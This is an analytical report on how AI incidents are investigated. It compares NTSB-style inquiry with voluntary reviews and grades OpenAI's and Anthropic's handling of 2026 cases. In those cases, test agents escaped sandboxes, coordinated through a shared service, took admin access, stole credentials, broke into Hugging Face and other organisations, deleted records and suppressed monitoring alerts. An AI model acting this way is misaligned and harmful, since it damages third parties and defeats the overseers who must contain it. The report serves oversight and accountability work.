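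The redactions also covered central parts of the argument. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems), reports that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow its research down. He also quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most shaped METR's conclusions about risk. Readers could see those conclusions but could not check all of the reasoning behind them.

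This doesn't show that the October terms have failed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the project began well before the agreement on embedded evaluators and was separate from it. Anthropic also had a plausible reason for secrecy, because competitors would value details of how fast its research moves and why. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month too, so investors had an unusually strong interest in the same details.

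The two reports show why it helps to make investigators state how much the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had opened with an assurance like the one in METR's OpenAI report. A reader who knows this standard wording can tell at once that the November report, with its missing findings, deserves more caution.

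Another safeguard is to let outsiders read what the company has redacted. For METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to the unredacted version of its report on whether the model might engage in sabotage, and METR assessed the redactions against four criteria. The public still couldn't read the redacted passages, but it no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone to judge whether the redactions were reasonable.

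### The National Transportation Safety Board

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates civil aviation accidents and many serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water, so an airline doesn't choose who investigates its crashes. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because investigators may need to criticise the department's rules and inspectors.

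The NTSB's investigators can enter an accident site, examine a company's records and subpoena documents and testimony. The NTSB decides what to ask and publishes its own report. It can't fine a company or change a regulation, but it issues safety recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department.

The NTSB still needs companies' technical help. For example, few people outside Boeing know how to take apart a Boeing door. Under its party system, the NTSB invites companies, unions and others with useful technical knowledge to help establish the facts. These parties can't be represented by lawyers or insurers, and they need the NTSB's approval to release information about the investigation. They can submit proposed conclusions, but the NTSB's staff do the analysis and write the report without them.

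The NTSB enforced these rules against Boeing after a panel blew off one of the company's 737 MAX jets in January 2024. When a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters that June, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information the investigation was producing. In OpenAI's case, the company could restrict what the investigators published, and they had no comparable power over it.

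The law also bars anyone from using the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence in a claim for damages, although courts can use the facts that its investigators collect. This gives companies and witnesses less reason to dispute the wording of its reports. But victims may have to pay their own experts to prove what the NTSB has already found.

NTSB investigations can cover the response to an accident as well as its cause. In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The railway and its contractors feared that a tank car of vinyl chloride might explode, and recommended releasing and burning the contents of five cars. The local fire chief, who was in charge of the response, agreed. The NTSB found in 2024 that the burn had been unnecessary. The chemical's manufacturer had doubted that a dangerous reaction was happening, but nobody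 had told the fire chief. The NTSB was able to examine escalation and deliberation, which METR had no mandate to do at OpenAI.

The case also exposed a weakness of the party system. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, accused Norfolk Southern of withholding information and of "unprecedented and reprehensible" abuse of the process. The railway defended its conduct. The research institute RAND had already warned in *Safety in the Skies* (1999) that companies facing lawsuits have a conflict of interest when they help an investigation. An AI developer helping an inquiry would have the same conflict, and it would probably be more severe because the developer may be the only organisation that understands its model.

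### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, the closest public model for judging a technology company's response to an incident, had much weaker powers. It could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to cooperate. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year. Its members were government officials and private experts.

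Its best-known report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), examined how hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials. The hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof that they were allowed into accounts. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of decisions by Microsoft and a corporate culture that gave security too little priority. It also criticised Microsoft for failing to detect the key's theft on its own, since the State Department had noticed the intrusion first and told the company.

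The board was just as specific about disclosure. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. In November, it admitted to the board that this account was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until 12 March 2024, when the board was finishing its review and had repeatedly asked about a correction. Without the board's review, outsiders would have known that Microsoft had updated a blog post, but not that it had left the statement online for about four months after admitting it was wrong.

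The review shows that investigators can make substantial progress without legal powers if the government backs them and the company has a lot to lose by refusing to cooperate. Microsoft had a strong reason to cooperate because it sells software to much of the federal government. An AI developer with few government contracts might have declined. The board's use of industry experts also created conflicts of interest. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked at Google, a Microsoft competitor, so an acting deputy chair replaced her for the review.

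In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board therefore could not finish its investigation of Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Microsoft had not controlled the board, but the board could exist only as long as the department's leaders supported it.

NTSB members have more legal protection, since a president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless removed the agency's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, so even an investigator that is independent of companies may not be independent of politicians.

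### A federal investigator for AI incidents

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena have proposed a federal investigator for AI incidents. Some of METR's critics on LessWrong want something similar. One asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and suggested making investigations compulsory once an incident reaches a set severity.

If Congress used California's definition of a critical safety incident as the threshold for investigations, the investigator would have no authority over incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which the state said did not qualify. A lower threshold would bring in far more cases than any agency could handle, so the investigator would need the freedom to choose which ones to investigate, including near misses.

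Cost is an obvious objection. The NTSB had a budget of about $140 million in 2024 and around 400 staff. An agency for AI incidents could be much smaller, since it might take on only a few major cases a year, but those cases would be expensive. METR's inquiry used about $400,000 of computing to study roughly a week of activity, and it still left important questions open. The agency would also have to hire people whom AI companies pay very well. It could borrow specialists from METR and similar groups for each case, provided it checked whether they hoped to work later with the company under investigation.

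Secrecy is a more serious objection. An investigator who can see everything might leak a model's design to competitors or reveal to criminals how an attack worked. Outside groups are also targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. A federal agency holding transcripts from every major developer would attract more capable attackers. It could reduce the danger by examining the most sensitive records on each developer's premises, as METR did.

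Protecting trade secrets is a weaker argument against letting the agency control publication. The law restricts what the NTSB can reveal about trade secrets, but lets it publish them if it decides this is necessary to protect health and safety, after giving the company a chance to comment. An AI investigator could follow the same rule and publish the date of a warning or the reason for a delay, while withholding details of how the developer trained its model.

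The strongest objection to compulsory investigations is that they could make companies less candid. Staff who expect a subpoena may write less down or send every awkward question through a lawyer, and managers may choose not to search old logs. This concern extends beyond the industry, since METR also worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders.

The voluntary system already lets a developer with something to hide avoid scrutiny by inviting no investigators. A federal investigator wouldn't need an invitation. It could encourage candour by keeping its conclusions out of damages claims, as the NTSB does, and by barring retaliation against employees who speak to it. Congress would also have to require developers to keep logs and penalise them for destroying any, or they could still avoid scrutiny by keeping fewer records.

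## OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion, assessed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. How OpenAI responded is a separate question from whether it should have prevented the break-in. An assessment of the response has to start more than six weeks before the break-in, when OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble.

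### The timeline

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August includes a table of events timed to the minute. These are the main dates for judging the response:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a shared software service as a message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test called ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
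| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have administrator-level control of the shared service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident affects OpenAI's data |
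| 19 July | The monitoring tool raises another alert, and responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test completely |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

The intervals between these dates are easy to misread:

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June | Complete block on the test, 20 July | 23 days |
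| Start of the break-in, 11 July | Alert of 19 July | 8 days |
| Alert of 19 July | Notice to Hugging Face, 20 July | About 1 day |
| Disclosure, 21 July | Full report, 26 August | 36 days |

OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July, so the test did not run continuously for 23 days. Responders began stopping the test on 19 July, a day before the block was complete.

The eight-day figure makes OpenAI look better than it should. The 19 July alert was about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI's report lists no alert about the break-in itself.

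OpenAI was quick to tell Hugging Face, doing so within a day, although Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by then. The 36 days before the full report seem reasonable for an investigation of this size, especially since OpenAI published an update on 29 July and gave a conference talk in the meantime.

### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face's security team first noticed many simultaneous break-in attempts, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, which reports a talk by the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf. Some attempts were clumsy, but there were so many at once that the team soon suspected the attacker was not an ordinary human.

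Hugging Face's team then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work. The team had to switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record. This correction was useful because other victims will also need to study attacks quickly.

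According to KQED, Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion without help, several days before OpenAI realised that its own test was the source. Hugging Face's evidence helped OpenAI trace the attack to its agents. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

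The Record wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI's own alert led it to the credentials, so it would have found those anyway. But it would probably have taken longer to learn what the agents had done with them.

In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report that OpenAI contributed to. OpenAI's own update that day had seven bullet points, according to Fortune (2026).

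### Outcome and reaction

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, but Hugging Face found no effect on its models or applications. Wolf said the agents had stolen no critical data.

The harm was less than hundreds of agents could have done, but OpenAI's response deserves little credit for that. Hugging Face ended the intrusion, and the agents were looking for answers to a test, not for data to sell. OpenAI's staff found the compromise on 5 July, before the break-in. They had more power to prevent the break-in than to change any other outcome, and their failure to prevent it counts against them.

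The public reaction was hostile. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand more details, according to CyberScoop. Alabama issued a subpoena over what its attorney general's office called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird complained that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test". These criticisms are mainly about prevention, and would be just as true if OpenAI had responded perfectly from late May onwards.

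Specific questions were more useful. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had posted a list of 13 things OpenAI should explain. The security company Penligent listed eight missing facts, including which models took part and what they had accessed. OpenAI's August report supplies most of those facts. By then OpenAI had also let Greenblatt and two METR researchers examine the agents' behaviour, but not its own response to the intrusion.

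### What responders could have known in June

By the end of their investigation on 27 June, responders knew that agents in the test were using a shared service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue. Perhaps they thought an alert about agents scanning a network was nothing to worry about because hacking is expected in a hacking test.

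The staff could not have known that agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later, and hindsight bias makes that attack look more foreseeable than it was. It would also help to know how often the same tool had raised alerts about harmless tests. If it did so daily, the staff had some reason to relax.

However, they could have discovered two important facts. Another team had seen the message board and unauthorised internet access a month earlier, so asking colleagues could have shown that this was more than one odd test. On 26 June, the day before the alert, agents had also gained administrator access to the shared service and created accounts for themselves. Checking the service's list of administrators would have revealed those accounts.

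Pausing the test for a day to check would have done little harm, so it was worth doing even if the staff saw only a small chance that agents would get into somebody else's systems. Their advice was therefore a mistake on the evidence available at the time, though an understandable one.

The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, responders knew that agents had taken over a system they were supposed to use only for fetching software. The responders closed the route the agents had used, removed a shared credential and told the system's maker about the flaw. These were sensible software repairs, but they did not change how the agents behaved. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way onto the internet.

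Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. Agents had also used the message board during training runs, and the model behind the attack was trained while the board existed. Someone would have had to combine what the different teams knew to see how far the problem went.

### The eight criteria

| Criterion | Grade | What outsiders still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Not met | How many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless |
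| Escalation | Not met | Whom the team that noticed the activity in late May told |
| Deliberation | Unknown | What options staff considered on 27 June, and who approved the restart on 7 July |
| Containment | Not met | Why staff took more than five hours to begin stopping the test on 19 July |
| Notification | Met | When the other affected parties received warnings |
| Investigation | Unknown | What OpenAI found when it reviewed its own response |
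| Disclosure | Met | How many related incidents remain unpublished, and how serious they were |
| Correction | Unknown | Whether the changes work |

**Detection.** OpenAI's staff or tools noticed the agents misbehaving on three occasions before the break-in, but the victim discovered the break-in first. Afterwards, agents worked against OpenAI's own network for another six days before an alert led anyone to stop them. OpenAI had software that reads models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not run the software on these tests.

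**Escalation** was the clearest failure. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that it existed or why it mattered. The observation from late May hadn't reached them either. So they had to judge how serious the July compromise was without the best evidence that it was part of a pattern.

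**Deliberation.** OpenAI's report includes the advice of 27 June but not the reasons for it or whether anyone disagreed. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains essentially no employee reasoning. The advice was poor, but staff may still have weighed the options and kept notes. The grade stays unknown until OpenAI releases some record of their reasoning.

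**Containment.** The evidence on 5 July plausibly meant, at worst, that agents could attack the service again by another route. Instead of acting on that risk, OpenAI repaired the known fault and restarted its hacking tests two days later. On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first step to stop the test. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

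Containment improved greatly after that. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model and its close relatives. It found another version of the model still running on 29 July, which suggests it lacked a complete list of where the model was in use. The later measures were good, but they don't make up for the restart that preceded the break-in.

**Notification.** OpenAI met this criterion. It contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face learned from the exchange who the attacker was. OpenAI might have made the connection a few days earlier if somebody had compared Hugging Face's 16 July announcement with the 5 July compromise, though OpenAI's account doesn't show that the link was obvious then.

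The agents also used an account on another company's storage service and broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI says it worked with affected third parties. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since been reviewing its agents' activity and notifying other organisations. Neither source gives dates for those notifications.

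OpenAI's technical investigation was thorough. The company traced related activity back to 20 April, reviewed millions of model runs and hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents with no way to succeed and no acceptable way to give up seem to have driven much of the activity. This suggests that better security alone is not enough and that agents also need training to stop when a task looks impossible.

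A complete investigation also has to cover organisational causes, such as why one team's warning didn't reach another. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Only half of this criterion is known to be met, so the overall grade is unknown.

OpenAI meets the disclosure criterion for this incident. It told the public one day after it made the connection, labelled its early account as incomplete, dated its update and later published a detailed chronology.

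That doesn't reveal much about how candid OpenAI would be if nobody else knew. Hugging Face already had the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so OpenAI would almost certainly have been exposed if it had stayed silent. The company's other incidents are a better test. SGGP, relaying NBC News, reports California's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but disclosed only 27 of those cases, at most a third. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are OpenAI's own count of cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial.

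### Why the starting date changes the score

OpenAI meets two of the eight criteria and fails three. Whether it meets the other three is unknown, so its score is between 25% (2 ÷ 8) and 62.5% (5 ÷ 8).

An evaluator who started on 19 July would probably pass OpenAI on escalation and containment as well. OpenAI would then meet four criteria and fail only on detection, for a score between 50% and 87.5%. The choice of start date may explain why people disagree so much about the response. OpenAI's spokesman defends it by listing what the company has done since the incident, such as publishing reports and strengthening safeguards, while critics mostly point to the weeks before.

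The lower range is the right one, because handling starts with the first warning sign.

### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI says its agents had learned to cheat, persist with seemingly impossible tasks, communicate without permission and adopt one another's goals. It also says the tests lacked many of the safeguards in its public products. It says of its own response that misbehaving agents don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising them can take expertise from several teams.

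This is a plausible account of why escalation failed. Someone looking for human intruders may dismiss strange activity once it turns out to come from a test, and a researcher who sees an agent leaving notes may not consider it a security problem. But this account doesn't explain the restart, because an administrator-level compromise is clearly a security incident.

OpenAI also described its own fault in two different ways on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the accompanying blog post that they "should have". Only "should have" amounts to admitting a mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted the milder "could have".

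The security firm IANS Research took the less forgiving view in the headline of its *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). That view is fair, as long as it doesn't obscure the faults in training and testing that made the agents dangerous.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the claim that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight.

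Ignoring a warning sign is much worse than missing one. The published evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders missed the signs because their staff didn't tell them. The staff on call in June saw a sign but misjudged it. Neither failure amounts to knowingly letting a dangerous activity continue, which would be so serious that good marks elsewhere couldn't offset it. The claim about constant oversight looks stronger, since OpenAI concedes that its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these tests. No court has ruled on any of this.

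*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in response to the lawsuit that it seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Other developers' models have also broken into companies, so he has a point about prevention, but his response doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

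### What the Senate asked

After OpenAI published its full account, Senator Richard Blumenthal still had to ask when the company's safety committee learned of the breaches and which related incidents had occurred.

OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was overseeing its review, so the committee must have known about the incident by then. To assess escalation, an evaluator needs to know whether the committee had heard about the 5 July compromise before the tests restarted, and the announcement doesn't show this.

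California seems to have obtained at least a count of related incidents, but few details. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, relaying CyberScoop, reports that the state's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state is right, OpenAI's score belongs near the bottom of its range.

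### The promised corrections

OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, training and incident response. Three of its promises address the failures of May to July directly.

OpenAI is developing severity triggers, a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff had seen both by the end of May, so a working trigger would have led them to escalate the matter more than a month before the break-in.

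Under the 30-minute rule, staff paged about the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. They no longer need proof of danger before they stop a test. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, so a pause should follow within about an hour of detection, compared with the more than five hours responders took on 19 July.

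The weak point of this rule is the term "false positive". The alert on 27 June was accurate, and responders could attribute it to a hacking test. Under the new rule, responders might still dismiss such an alert as a false positive because they know which test caused it. OpenAI could prevent this by stating that an alert is a false positive only if no agent crossed a boundary.

Clearer decision rights would establish who can stop a run, isolate a system, notify a victim or approve a restart. They would have mattered most before 7 July. OpenAI hasn't published which roles have this authority, so outsiders can't yet use the new rules to tell who was responsible for a decision.

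OpenAI lists many of these measures under the heading "Changes made", but describes several as work it is still doing or will do. It gives no deadlines for that work and doesn't say who is responsible for it. The company did say in August, however, that the automated alerts were already paging researchers and engineers.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company had used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. It would be fairer to try the monitors on an incident their designers had never seen. A page would not have stopped the test by itself either, since staff received an alert in June and let the agents carry on.

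### The record since August

OpenAI has become more willing to stop work. After the break-in, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Delays like these are expensive, so they are better evidence of this change than anything the company wrote in its plan.

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its newest models for a second time. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* links the pause to incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks on US government websites. According to OpenAI, the immediate trigger came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions.

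Less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan, an agent again got past a limit on internet access, which is a bad sign for the security fixes. OpenAI responded much better than in June, because it stopped the affected run and then paused other work. To judge whether the new rules made the difference, outsiders would need to know when the first alert arrived, who received it and how long the agent kept running.

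OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns. This suggests that such concerns can now reach people with the power to act on them, even when acting is expensive. But executives have days or weeks to think about a launch, so this decision can't show whether someone on call at night would pause a test within 30 minutes.

The plan could also fail because its 30-minute rule works only if the alert arrives. Boone reports that Bonta cited an early October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, OpenAI published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The company deserves credit for publishing both results, but they make it more important that staff can stop an agent without relying on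 a single monitor.

### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers called the stated reason a pretext. Balesni said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Korbak said the explanation for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, although such contact was part of his job, according to The Insider.

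Punishing an employee for a warning would be a failure that nothing could offset, but the public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI did this. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, though that only shows how people reacted. OpenAI also says there was a further breach of trust, which it hasn't described publicly. An independent reviewer with access to the messages and the company's policies could probably settle much of the dispute.

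Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals may weaken its corrections. The researchers warned that former colleagues would become afraid to speak. Severity triggers help only if people use them, and an engineer who isn't sure whether a warning contains sensitive information may now hesitate to send it.

### The missing review

In August, OpenAI said it was still examining the practices that shaped its detection and response before the break-in. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published the result.

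This review could resolve more of the unknown grades than any other document. To do so, it would have to explain the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, give the job titles of the people responsible for them, and say what happened to the warning from late May. If OpenAI added a record of every severe alert since August, with the time from each page to the pause that followed, outsiders could begin to check whether the 30-minute rule works.

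## Anthropic's evaluation breaches and OpenAI's Medicare notice, assessed

OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face intrusion quiet, but two other cases from 2026 might have stayed secret if the developers had not disclosed them. Anthropic and OpenAI each searched old records of their models' activity and found break-ins that the victims had apparently missed. Anthropic contacted the organisations three days after it found the first breaches, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government.

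### Anthropic's search

Anthropic's models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, and some of them attacked real organisations.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | A model breaks into an outside system, and nobody notices |
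| April | The earliest of the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed first |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing 141,006 past test runs and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | It identifies three breaches |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and tries to contact the three organisations, reaching two |
| 30 July | It tells the public |
| August | It discovers that its search missed some transcripts |
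| 31 August | It describes its corrections and says outside tests have resumed |
| 9 September | It discloses the January breach and withdraws part of its July explanation |

The July dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for looking even though no victim had complained. Its search may also have helped Google and Meta. Irregular alerted them to their own breaches in late July, possibly because of Anthropic's notice on 27 July, though the published dates don't prove it.

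The earlier delay counts against Anthropic, because the breaches don't seem to have been very hard to find. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day of its review and all three incidents by the second. According to Anthropic, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm. In the January breach, the model was unable to abort its task and then went on to break in, and a person skimming the transcript might well have noticed the failure to abort.

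Anthropic had reasons to worry before OpenAI's announcement, although the search looks easier in hindsight than it was because that announcement had shown Anthropic what to look for. In April, Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because it was using so many autonomous agents, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

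The first search was also incomplete, so the January breach stayed hidden for longer. The gap didn't leave a dangerous test running, because Anthropic had stopped every cyber evaluation on 23 July, not only the ones it suspected. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found the four known breaches again and nothing else as serious.

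That is reassuring, but Anthropic still referred to three incidents in its long post of 31 August and didn't mention the missing transcripts, which it had noticed that month. Perhaps it hadn't finished scanning them, but a sentence warning that the number might rise would have been enough.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test machines connected to the internet. Neither company had checked the connections carefully enough or monitored the logs in real time, and the models' instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developer intends. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped attacking after identifying its target as real.

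By 31 August, Anthropic had added two faults in the models to its explanation. The models seemed to interpret evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company also suspected that flaws in its training had contributed. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that earlier models had cheated on, or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less.

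This experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce similar behaviour, but not that it caused these breaches. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no single root cause in its training. Biased reasoning hadn't become more common during training, which is some evidence that the training tasks didn't directly encourage it.

The September analysis also undermined the explanation Anthropic had accepted in July, that the models attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. To check this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. Making the environment look more real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

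Anthropic also took comfort too early from its newest model, based on a single case in which the model stopped attacking. When researchers restarted the model, it usually continued the attack, so Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been lucky.

Anthropic also expanded its account of the harm. It wrote in July that in the worst breach, Claude Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In September, it added in a summary diagram that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anyone who relied on the July post would have underestimated the damage.

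Even so, replacing a flattering explanation with a worse one is what an honest investigator should do. The largest remaining gap is that Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular but doesn't explain in its July account who misunderstood what, or why nobody caught the mistake between January and July.

### Whether the corrections work

Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that the test environment is sealed and that the exercise has a solution, to state which systems are in scope, and to monitor every run live. It also wants them to give the model an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling it that it has no access. This change is sensible because a false claim about the environment may have helped mislead the models.

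Anthropic's own checks suggest that its models still need work. In a recreation of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the original breaches. But a separate monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

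Publishing these results counts in Anthropic's favour. The results also support its decision to add several layers of protection before restarting outside tests, whereas OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests in July after repairing one route. But nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of whether the layers work together.

### The agreement with METR

METR could settle some of this, because it will investigate all four breaches under an agreement that Anthropic announced on 9 September. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the breaches, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, compared with the six days that the investigators at OpenAI had on site, and both sides can agree to extend it.

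The results of METR's inquiry into the hacking don't appear to have come out by December 2026. Readers could easily mistake METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for them, because this heavily redacted report on the company's research came out on 5 November, about eight weeks after the announcement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the inquiry. On 23 November, the list of updates from METR still had no report on the breaches, but this isn't conclusive because the list also omits its August report on OpenAI.

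Anthropic said it would give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, so the wait isn't a bad sign in itself. When the report arrives, readers should check how much of the evidence is missing.

METR would help most in judging the response by establishing whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw a warning sign before 23 July. If someone did and the tests continued, Anthropic's handling would look much worse.

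### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. During the task, the model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

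Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament on 23 November. The dates are in Australian time:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
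| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the breach |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |
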